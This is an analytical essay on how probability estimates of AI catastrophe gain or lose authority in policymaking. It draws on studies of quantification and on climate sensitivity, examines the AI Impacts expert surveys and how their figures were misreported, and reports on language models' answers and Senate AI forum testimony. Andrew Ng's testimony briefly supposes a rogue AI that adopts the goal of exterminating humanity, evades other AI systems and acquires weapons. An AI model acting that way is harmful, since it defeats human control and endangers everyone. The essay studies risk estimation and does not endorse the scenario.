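# How numerical estimates of AI catastrophe gain and lose authority in policymaking

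## Why officials trust numbers, and what an AI catastrophe estimate is

An AI catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, sometimes by a given date. People who build or study AI have given figures such as 5, 10 or 25 per cent. Many call their figure a p(doom), an informal name for one person's probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparably bad outcome. A few such figures have come up in the US Congress since 2023. Governments already had experience with catastrophe estimates from nuclear power, spaceflight and disease laboratories, and historians and sociologists have spent decades studying why officials trust numbers.

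A number's evidential weight is different from its authority. Evidential weight is how much data, tested theory or proven forecasting skill supports the number. Authority is its power to be repeated, to set the terms of a debate or to change a decision. A number can have much of one and little of the other. A guess from a famous person can dominate a hearing, and an agency can shelve a careful estimate because nobody there knows what to do with it.

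### What the figure leaves out

"There is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe" is hard to use because a listener cannot tell which outcome it refers to. "Catastrophe" could mean human extinction, a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild, or a world in which everyone is alive but AI systems hold power that people cannot take back. Someone could, without contradiction, put 2 per cent on extinction and 15 per cent on any of these outcomes happening, and a reporter could quote either figure as that person's p(doom).

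The time horizon matters as much. A constant chance of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 1 per cent over ten years and about 9.5 per cent over a century, so the same belief can sound negligible or alarming depending on the period. An estimate with no end date covers all future centuries.

The conditions behind an estimate are easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher sees a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if someone builds AI that outperforms people at everything, and a 50 per cent chance that anyone does so this century. The unconditional figure is then 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5), ignoring any catastrophe from weaker systems. Government policy is a condition too. A forecaster who expects states to step in will give a lower number than one who assumes they do nothing. A legislator deciding whether to step in needs one estimate for acting and another for not acting, but an unconditional forecast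 blends the two.

Estimates also differ in method. The figure might be the median answer to a survey, a result calculated from a chain of estimated steps, or a number someone gave when pressed by an interviewer.

### Frequencies, models and degrees of belief

The per cent sign looks the same whatever the method, though methods differ a great deal in the evidential weight they can supply.

A measured frequency comes from counting. If 180 of last year's 1,000 trains on a commuter line ran late, the frequency of late trains was 18 per cent, and the main uncertainty is whether this year will resemble last year. A modelled probability comes from a theory or simulation of how something works. Weather services run a model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 70 runs out of 100 produce rain tomorrow, that result is the basis for forecasting a 70 per cent chance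 of rain. Forecasters can quickly find out if the model is wrong by checking how often it rained on the days they gave a 70 per cent chance. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to model the probability of reactor accidents that are too rare to estimate by counting. A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, as when an applicant leaves a job interview 80 per cent sure of getting the post.

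Subjective probabilities can still be useful, because a person who makes many such judgements about events in the near future builds up a record that others can check. AI catastrophe estimates are almost always subjective, since there is no series of past AI catastrophes to count, and even estimators who multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps usually choose each one by judgement. But no one can build up a record of forecasting extinction, because it happens at most once and would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

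### Numbers as a defence against distrust

The sociology of quantification suggests that officials want such numbers for reasons only partly related to their accuracy.

The best-known version of this case is the historian Theodore Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) argues more briefly that people insist on impersonal rules when they face distrust. Small, close-knit groups can settle matters by shared skill and informal judgement. Numbers suit audiences far outside the group, who cannot tell a sound judgement from a biased one. Porter cites the French social researcher Frédéric Le Play, who thought in 1885 that a state run by a hereditary aristocracy hardly needed statistics, because its members had been raised to govern. Porter also notes that parapsychology was among the first branches of psychology to adopt statistical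 tests, because its claims were so suspect that its researchers needed as much objectivity as they could get.

His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal dams and waterways. The Corps long operated within a patronage system, in which the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and did not check its calculations closely. A 1936 flood control act required the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before any new flood-control project could go ahead. The law had little immediate effect, and opposition from electricity companies and railways changed more. The electricity companies, which saw public dams as creeping socialism, argued at congressional hearings that the Corps had exaggerated its benefits by ignoring how power consumption varies over the day. Railways made similar complaints about canals. They seldom won, but the Corps now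 had to explain its sampling, its freight forecasts and its interest rates.

The Corps had even more trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To prevent another, the Bureau of the Budget and later the courts pushed the agencies towards uniform methods, and the agencies increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them.

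Porter half agrees with critics who describe cost-benefit analysis as rule by experts. He argues that economists got close to the decisions only because everyone assumed they added nothing of their own, a power he calls "grounded in a presumption of impotence". American accountants had a similar experience. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of their leaders argued that figures by themselves often mislead and that investors needed a professional's interpretation. But regulators wanted standard categories, and the profession had to set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. On this view, heavy reliance on calculation is often a sign that a profession is too weak to be allowed to use its discretion. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights his closing example of high-energy physicists,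 who judge results mainly by their detailed knowledge of one another.

Porter uses the term "mechanical objectivity" for the trust that comes from following explicit rules. (The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison apply it instead to images that a machine such as a camera produces without a scientist's selection, according to Passi and Jackson's 2018 paper *Trust in Data Science*.) It appeals to unelected officials because, in a line from Porter's book quoted by Jensen, Rouquier and Croissant (2018), "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Their paper, *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions*, compares citation measures with the promotions of about 600 researchers at CNRS, the French national research organisation. The best single measure recovered only half of the promotions that committees had made, which gives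 some idea of how far a rule can depart from judgement but doesn't show whether the committees or the measure chose better.

In Porter's terms, a p(doom) has almost no mechanical objectivity. No rulebook produces it, and two careful people can arrive at figures a hundred times apart without either making a procedural mistake. An official who acts on one cannot say that the method left no choice. If Porter is right, agencies will probably find these numbers hard to use, and any authority the numbers have will probably come from the standing of the person who states them. This is closer to how physicists trust each other than to how the Corps defended its dams, but legislators lack the physicists' inside knowledge of whom to trust.

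### What happens to a question once it has a number

Porter explains why people turn to numbers, and others have studied how numbers then affect what they measure. *A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) defines quantification as the production and communication of numbers and treats it as a social activity with several dimensions. These include the work it takes, the authority it confers and "reactivity", which means that people change their behaviour in response to a measure. For example, Jensen and colleagues point out that scientists who know a citation index will decide their careers can cite whichever of their own papers fall just short of counting towards it.

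An earlier article by Espeland and Stevens, from 1998, was about commensuration, the conversion of unlike qualities into amounts of a single measure. Economists do this when they express clean air and saved travel time in money. Commensuration lets people compare and rank things that had no common scale, but it leaves out whatever made them different in kind. A catastrophe estimate puts extinction on the same scale as floods and pandemics, so a treasury can include it in its calculations. It also tends to merge quite different outcomes, such as everyone dying and everyone living under machines they cannot overrule, into one figure for "doom".

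Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, is more critical. She groups risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling as predictive methods that help governments manage and reassure, and she finds the same faults in all of them. They concentrate on what analysts already know, so their technical polish makes them look more complete than they are. They exclude people whose objections do not fit the experts' terms, so value judgements go undebated. They also cope badly with challenges to their starting assumptions. Her example is toxic chemical testing, which has become more refined but still assumes that people are exposed to one chemical at a time. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which a US-designed chemical plant in India released a gas that killed thousands, the industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but it developed no new way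 to assess the danger of moving a technology into a very different industrial setting.

One of Jasanoff's criticisms may support the use of catastrophe estimates. She observes that well-defined, short-term risks attract more attention than vague, long-term ones. If she is right, a rough number for a vague, long-term risk might correct a bias by giving officials something to compare with the risks they already measure. It might instead only make a vague worry look more precise than it is, and only particular cases can show which happens.

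### Who doubts the number

Catastrophe estimates pass from the people who make them to people who do not know how they were made, and confidence in them can change on the way. *The Certainty Trough* (1998), by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had earlier studied nuclear missile guidance, describes one common pattern. People who produce the knowledge have real doubts because they know its weak points. People who use it and are committed to it, but do not produce it, have the fewest doubts, and people alienated from the whole enterprise have the most. MacKenzie therefore rejects as too simple the expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most while the ignorant fear it. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of doubt against distance from the production of the knowledge.

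Lahsen tested the idea on climate modelling by interviewing and observing modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found it too simple. So many groups contribute to a large climate model that producers and users are hard to tell apart. She also disputes the assumption that producers are the best judges of their work, since modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see flaws in their own models.

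Both points apply to AI, where a person can be close to the technology or to the making of an estimate. Training large AI systems does not give an engineer a reliable method for calculating the chance of extinction. The producer of a subjective probability is whoever states it, and that person is well placed to know how much went into it. A legislator who repeats the figure knows this only if the caveats come with it. Lahsen's finding is also a reason not to defer entirely to the producer, since someone who works on a technology every day may misjudge it in ways an outsider can see.

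### The climate sensitivity range as an anchoring device

Policymakers can keep using a number for decades while the evidence for it changes. One example is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Basic physics gives a little over 1°C, and the rest depends on feedbacks that are hard to model, especially how clouds respond. In 1979 the Charney Report, from the US National Academy of Sciences, put the sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, notes that this range was based on physical intuition and the results of only two early climate models.

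The range stayed in use, and Lahn's *Boundary Objects* traces how that use widened. Modellers first used sensitivity as a convenient way to compare one model with another. Report writers then adopted it as a brief way to tell policymakers how much warming to expect. In 1995 Bert Bolin, chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, presented the range as one of the main scientific messages at the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, in Berlin. By then people were treating sensitivity as a measurable property of the planet, which created demand for research to determine its value.

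In 1998 van der Sluijs and colleagues, in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*, called the range an anchoring device, meaning a figure that stays fixed in policy debate while the science beneath it changes. The range had stayed the same for two decades while knowledge of the climate changed dramatically. Scientists kept its endpoints but adjusted what it meant. Modellers, other scientists and policy specialists each understood it somewhat differently, but they tacitly agreed to treat it as the same concept. Van der Sluijs and colleagues saw this vagueness as useful because it let groups with different needs work together. But van der Sluijs (2010) later argued that the IPCC's consensus approach gives too little attention to both scientific and political dissent.

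Later assessments moved the range less than one might expect. The IPCC's 2007 report raised the lower end to 2°C and named about 3°C as the most likely value (Pearce, 2013). The 2013 report returned to 1.5°C to 4.5°C, partly because studies of recorded temperatures were giving lower results than models and studies of ancient climates. It gave no most likely value because the lines of evidence disagreed. The 2021 report gives a best estimate of 3°C and a range of 2°C to 5°C. That range is still three degrees wide, and a policymaker who remembered only the endpoints would miss the main improvement, which is in the probability attached to the range. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) explains that the 2013 range had a 66 per cent chance of containing the true value, while the 2021 range has a chance of 90 per cent or more.

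The original range also had more authority in 1979 than the evidence justified, even though it turned out to be roughly right. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that the uncertainty in the Charney Report was "way, way too small" given how much its authors did not know. Thirty-five years later, scientists gave the same range with a much better understanding of the climate.

### Grades of authority, and a test for excess

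A number can have influence in several senses. In the weakest, people cite it in speeches and reports, perhaps with no further effect.

A number with more authority sets the terms of the debate, even for its opponents. The target of keeping warming below 2°C gained this much authority. Lahn describes how developing countries and activists who thought 2°C unsafe asked for a limit of 1.5°C or 1°C, and did not object to organising climate policy around a temperature limit.

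At the highest grade, the number changes a decision. Global warming potentials, which convert other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, reached this grade. The United States and some other countries wanted a treaty that covered more than carbon dioxide, and the IPCC's first assessment supplied a way to compare the gases. The comparison depends heavily on how many years of warming one counts, so the scientists published values for three time horizons "as candidates for discussion". Negotiators treated the metric as settled fact, which is a fair illustration of MacKenzie's trough. It later became a basis for national commitments and the price of carbon credits.

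One can test whether a number has too much authority by asking whether the decision would have differed if the people who made it had seen the method and the full range. If it would have, the number influenced the decision more than its evidence warranted. Otherwise, the number did no damage to that decision, even if it was badly founded.

The climate sensitivity range mostly passes. Dessler doubts that refinements within the range make much difference to what governments should do, which is to cut emissions as fast as they can without too much disruption. Hausfather cites a study by Joeri Rogelj and colleagues in which a sensitivity close to 2°C would delay the deadline for net-zero emissions by only about a decade. But he also cites an economic study by Chris Hope, which estimates that halving the uncertainty would be worth trillions of dollars because governments could set the speed of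 the cuts more accurately. So the decision to cut emissions probably did not depend on the false tidiness of the range, but the timetable may have. Global warming potentials look more doubtful, since a different time horizon would have changed the relative price of each gas.

The test also works for numbers that officials discount. If an agency ignored an estimate but would have acted on it had it known how carefully the estimate was made, the number had too little authority. Either way, the answer is a judgement about something that did not happen, so it needs supporting evidence, such as minutes, earlier drafts, or what the same body did once the full range was released. The test is weakest for framing, where there may be no single decision to examine. In that case it makes more sense to look for options that officials stopped discussing once they had the number.

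Four questions supply most of the facts that the test requires, for AI and for older technologies alike.

1. Who made the number, and how? This settles which kind of probability it is and what outcome, date and conditions go with it.
2. Who asked for it? An agency under a legal duty to produce a figure will make and defend it differently from a researcher who offers one in an interview.
3. Which decision had a place for it? The 1936 flood control law had an exact place for a ratio of benefits to costs. A probability of extinction has no obvious place in most laws, and a number without one may be cited for years and change nothing.
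4. What happened when somebody challenged it?

Challenging a number can strengthen its authority or weaken it. Hostile questions from the utilities and railways forced the Corps to spell out its methods, and the dispute left cost-benefit analysis more firmly established. The reverse happened to a table in the IPCC's 2007 report, which set out the emission cuts that developed countries as a group would need to make to meet the 2°C target. At the UN talks in Bali, the table became so central to the argument over fair shares that people called it the Bali Box. At first a broad group of countries could work with it. Then the scientists who had developed the figures published a further analysis of what developing countries would have to cut. Critics attacked the numbers as unfair, and the dispute exposed the judgements about fairness they had contained from the start. Lahn reports that the box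 lost its authority after that.

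## The survey of AI researchers and its five per cent median

The most quoted survey figure on AI catastrophe is probably the median AI researcher's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something about as bad. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Katja Grace, who leads the work, ran nearly the same questionnaire in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

People who repeat the figure usually mean the 2022 or the 2023 survey. AI Impacts reports in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that it wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them incomplete, a response rate of 17 per cent. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes, and AI Impacts asked respondents for their "current best guesses".

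Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran a much larger round in October 2023, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 each. About 18,500 invitations reached a working address, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) replied. A journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues followed in October 2025 and covers both years.

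The 2024 results have been slower to appear. In October 2025, Grace described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and a study from November 2026 still used the 2023 answers as its human comparison. The figure in circulation therefore comes from answers researchers gave at least three years ago.

### Four questions about the worst outcome

All participants got a broad question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

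Participants also got one of three narrower questions, assigned at random. The basic question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The last was the basic question with a limit of 100 years.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
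|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Basic: extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control: the same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Dated: the basic question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median for the question about losing control of AI was twice the median for the basic question, even though losing control is only one way of reaching the outcome in the basic question and so cannot be more probable. AI Impacts had found the same gap in 2022, when only 149 people answered the basic question and 162 answered the one about losing control. It suggested that the gap could come from either chance differences between the two groups or a known bias that makes a more specific story seem more likely. Chance is a weaker explanation now that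 much larger groups have produced the same medians.

The broad question produced the lowest mean, even though it assumes that somebody builds extremely capable AI, which should if anything raise the probability of disaster. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, which may have held the figure down.

The mean answers to the broad and basic questions also moved in different directions between 2022 and 2023. On the broad question the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents giving at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. On the basic question the mean rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent. The medians did not change, and the broad question's median had also been 5 per cent in 2016. Over the same year, the date by which respondents collectively saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047.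 People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 per cent even when opinion on either side of it changes considerably.

### One set of answers, three headlines

The choice of summary statistic can change the headline figure considerably, as an invented example shows. Suppose 21 researchers estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Five say 0 per cent, two say 1, one says 2, three say 5, four say 10, one says 15, two say 20, and the last three say 30, 60 and 90. The median is 5 per cent and the mean is 14 per cent.

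- The median is the eleventh answer when all 21 stand in order, which is 5 per cent.
- The answers add up to 294, so the mean is 294 ÷ 21 = 14 per cent.
- Ten of the 21, or 48 per cent, gave at least 10 per cent.

All three figures match the results of the broad question in 2022. The share of people who said zero also matches, at about a quarter in both cases. A journalist could accurately write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5 per cent, that researchers put it at 14 per cent on average, or that about half of them see at least a one in ten chance.

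The mean depends heavily on a few people. The two highest answers supply 150 of the 294 points. If those two people had said 10 per cent instead, the mean would drop to about 8 per cent, while the median and the share would stay the same. Something similar happened in the real data. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) lined up every answer to the broad question and found that the most notable change since 2016 was a new block of people who thought extremely bad outcomes likely. Over that time, the mean rose from 9 to 14 per cent and the median did not change.

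The share depends on the cut-off. On the broad question in 2023, 58 per cent of respondents gave at least 5 per cent, 38 per cent gave at least 10, and about one in ten gave at least 25. Because so many people choose exactly 10, it also matters whether the cut-off is "at least 10" or "more than 10". In the invented set, 48 per cent gave at least 10 but only 29 per cent gave more than 10. Grace and colleagues confuse the two in one place, writing that up to 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. That figure comes from the control question, whose median was 10 per cent, so no more than half can have gone above 10. It must be the share who gave 10 per cent or more.

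### Which version travelled

The survey reached the public mainly through the press. AI Impacts kept a list of notable citations of the 2022 survey, last updated in May 2023. Of its ten entries, five are from the New York Times, one each is from Bloomberg, Vox, The Economist and Politico, and one is an academic paper on law and AI. None is a parliamentary, congressional or government document, though the list ends too early to show whether officials used the figure later.

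Campaigners have favoured the share of researchers who gave at least 10 per cent. It lets them cite two large numbers, "half of researchers" sounds like a vote, and nobody has to explain what a median is. But a listener may think that experts put the risk at 10 per cent or more, when over half of them gave a lower number.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book calling for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, opens with this version. It reports that 48 per cent of "738 attendees" of NeurIPS and ICML gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The respondents had written papers for the conferences but may not have attended, and although 738 replied to some part of the survey, only 559 answered this question. The page leaves out the response rate, the median, the quarter of respondents who said zero,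 and the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. It also uses the 2022 result, although it quotes material from 2025 and the larger survey had by then put the share on the same question at 38 per cent.

The choice of version may not have changed anyone's conclusion. A footnote on the same page criticises the habit of trading p(doom) figures and argues that even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the field. On that view, the median would have supported the same conclusion as the share. The choice matters more for a reader who would act at 10 per cent but not at 5.

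*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty for a global halt, cites the 38 per cent figure from the 2023 survey and keeps the condition that AI outperforms humans at all tasks. It presents the figure, alongside personal estimates from well-known people such as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as evidence of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. The survey only weakly supports that claim, since respondents to the broad question disagreed widely and a majority gave less than 10 per cent.

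*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the survey's mean, reporting that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". Its sources for the range of expert estimates include Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. The number is correct for the survey question with a 100-year limit, but the paper omits the question's phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and so presents an estimate for two outcomes as an estimate for extinction alone. The decimal point also suggests more precision than the respondents' estimates had. The paper does warn that expert estimates run from near zero to near certainty and that definitions of doom differ.

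Some errors make the respondents look less worried than they were. The science news site IFLScience reported 5 per cent as the mean answer to both the basic and the dated question, when the means were 16.2 and 14.4 per cent. DailyAI, a technology news site, avoided this error by reproducing AI Impacts' announcement of January 2024. The announcement reported the median, included the words "or similar" and added that a third to a half of respondents gave answers above 10 per cent.

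Grace and colleagues warn that forecasting is difficult, that experts in a subject have tended to do it poorly, and that their own survey contains signs of inaccurate forecasting. This warning was the part of the paper least often repeated. One writer who did quote it, Shendruk (2026), used it to dismiss the whole exercise. *Stop trusting the extinction math* calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number.

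### Self-selection, framing and expertise

A common objection is that people worried about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about its future. A self-selected audience can be unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a version of the basic question before the event began, about three times the researchers' mean.

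Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and they paid participants and sent several reminders. They also compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Women and people working in industry were each about two-thirds as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but the comparison showed no sign of a large bias. Only about 10 per cent of participants said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The most convincing reply is in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where Grace looks only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent.

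That reply defends the median better than the other versions of the figure. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so having too many of them in the sample could raise the mean and the share of answers above 10 per cent while the median stayed at 5 per cent. The check also does not cover researchers who skipped the survey because they find the subject silly. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10 per cent of non-respondents avoid the survey because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high.

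Suppose that it is right, that all those people would have answered zero, and that the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did. The share giving at least 5 per cent on the broad question would drop from 58 to about 53 per cent, and the median would still be 5. The median would fall below 5 if about one in six non-respondents had not responded for this reason. It is therefore fairly robust, but with a response rate of 15 per cent it could still be biased in a way that nobody can measure directly.

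Critics have also objected that few respondents answered the extinction questions. This is mostly a misunderstanding, because AI Impacts showed each narrower question to a random part of the sample, and nearly everyone who saw one answered it. Critics also point out that the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, fund work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of this survey's funding went to respondents in order to reduce bias. The full questions and the anonymised answers are public, so outsiders don't have to rely on Grace's assurance.

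Framing effects are harder to answer. When respondents were asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of arriving, they typically gave a date 17 years away. When they were given fixed dates and asked for probabilities, their answers implied 34 years. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues accept that such differences are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of other unlikely events.

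AI researchers might be less suggestible because they work with numbers. Grace and colleagues add that the respondents with the most practice in thinking about AI risk gave higher estimates, not the lower ones one would expect if more exposure to small probabilities brought estimates down. This is only partly reassuring, since people who think a lot about AI risk may do so because they already believed it was high. A direct test would be to give a random half of the researchers the same examples of unlikely events.

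The last objection is that skill in building AI systems is not skill in forecasting. The survey paper acknowledges this, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave far lower figures in a separate exercise. The researchers may also know less about the arguments than their job titles suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts.

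Grace defends the survey in the *FAQ* on fairly modest grounds. She says it shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which others had often denied. She also argues that governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide to speed up or regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many informed people may be better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She treats the figures as rough estimates that need more analysis, and advises against acting on the exact numbers.

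The share of researchers who gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance is a measured frequency of answers to a questionnaire. It is good evidence that concern about extinction is common in the field. Another 10,000 respondents would strengthen that evidence, but would do much less to show whether the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, 0.5 per cent or 50 per cent.

### The same question put to 241 language models

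In November 2026, Kauk put the basic question, word for word, to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) covers 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered and asked for a probability, a 90 per cent interval, a main cause and a short explanation.

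The models' median answer was 10 per cent, twice the researchers' median. The models' answers also varied far less, with the middle 90 per cent running from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent among the 1,321 researchers. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88 per cent of the models' answers.

The models' close agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the survey and many articles about it. Kauk considers independent judgement unlikely and thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the training that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. About 18 per cent of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and other answers may have drawn on such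 sources without mentioning them.

The models did not simply copy the human result, since 10 per cent is neither the median nor the mean of the researchers' answers to this question. But it is the median for the control question and the cut-off in the version that campaigners quote most. A model trained on many sentences about researchers who see "at least a 10 per cent chance" could plausibly produce that number, though the study does not test this.

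Two findings might indicate that the models are doing more than echoing their training data. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Newer models also agreed with each other more closely. Kauk raises the possibility that models are gaining some knowledge of their own abilities, but notes that newer ones may agree more simply because they share more training data. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its best estimate, although it raised the upper end of the interval. This counts somewhat against the idea that the models were working out the risk, because extra reasoning would then probably have changed the best estimate.

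Kauk proposes keeping published estimates out of a model's training data to see whether its answer changes, which could separate the two explanations. Without that test, the 10 per cent figure is weak evidence about the risk, though it is better evidence of what chatbots tell people who ask. A legislator's aide who asks a chatbot will probably get a figure near 10 per cent, with little sign of how much researchers disagree. If the aide then lists that figure beside the survey as a second source, the aide may be counting some of the same opinions twice.

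## Personal estimates in the US Congress, 2023 to 2026

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked a room of AI specialists for their p(doom). They were attending the eighth of nine AI Insight Forums, private meetings that he and three other senators held because he considered ordinary committee hearings inadequate for the subject. That morning's topic was how to guard against "doomsday scenarios". Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports that the 17 participants each had 30 seconds or less to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.

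Participants in the Senate AI forums gave widely varying estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, and some declined to give one, a participant told Axios for *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but would not reveal his own figure. Several people said zero. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, gave a figure in the double digits. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, because the odds of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) or Russian roulette (about 17 per cent) would all be unacceptable. His advice to senators would therefore have been the same across a threefold range of estimates.

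Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejected the question, telling Miller that the threat "is not a probability, it's a decision problem". The senators were asking about an outcome that their own laws might change. Schumer could have met this objection by asking for one estimate with a particular law in force and another without it, though nobody could have justified the difference between them in 30 seconds.

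Russell also said that the people who gave an estimate of zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter, such as people who work for AI companies or invest in them.

### What participants put in writing

The organisers had asked for statements of up to five pages before the event, as Bourgon (2023) explains in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*. Senator Chuck Schumer's office, in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, lists 15 from participants. One of them contains a worked calculation. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, used his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* to estimate the chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction within 100 years. He broke the event into steps:

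1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng put this at less than 1 in 1,000.
2. Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and stop it. He put this at less than 1 in 100.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons. He put this at less than 1 in 100 too.

These multiply to 1 in 10 million. Ng added that at that rate, one would expect AI to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

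Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. A clear advantage over the answers given aloud is that a critic can point to a step that looks wrong, such as the last one. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. An AI system able to escape the notice of every other leading system would probably also be unusually good at getting hold of weapons, so its chance of success at that point could be far above 1 in 100. Because the three figures are multiplied together, making each ten times larger would give 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's result. The chain also describes only one route to extinction, so even a perfect estimate of it would understate the risk from all routes combined.

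Ng attributed the other side's estimates partly to self-interest. He wrote that large companies would benefit from regulation that kept out smaller rivals, that nonprofits raised money to fight imagined dangers, and that some individuals earned speaking fees by raising alarm. Russell had explained the estimates of zero in much the same way. Senators could not check either side's figures, and each side told them to consider the other's financial interests.

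Although Ng thought the risk vanishingly small, he asked Congress to fund bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Department of Energy, and to require them to work out realistic AI risk scenarios and quantify the chance of each. Russell, who thought the risk unacceptable, considered a probability the wrong thing to ask for.

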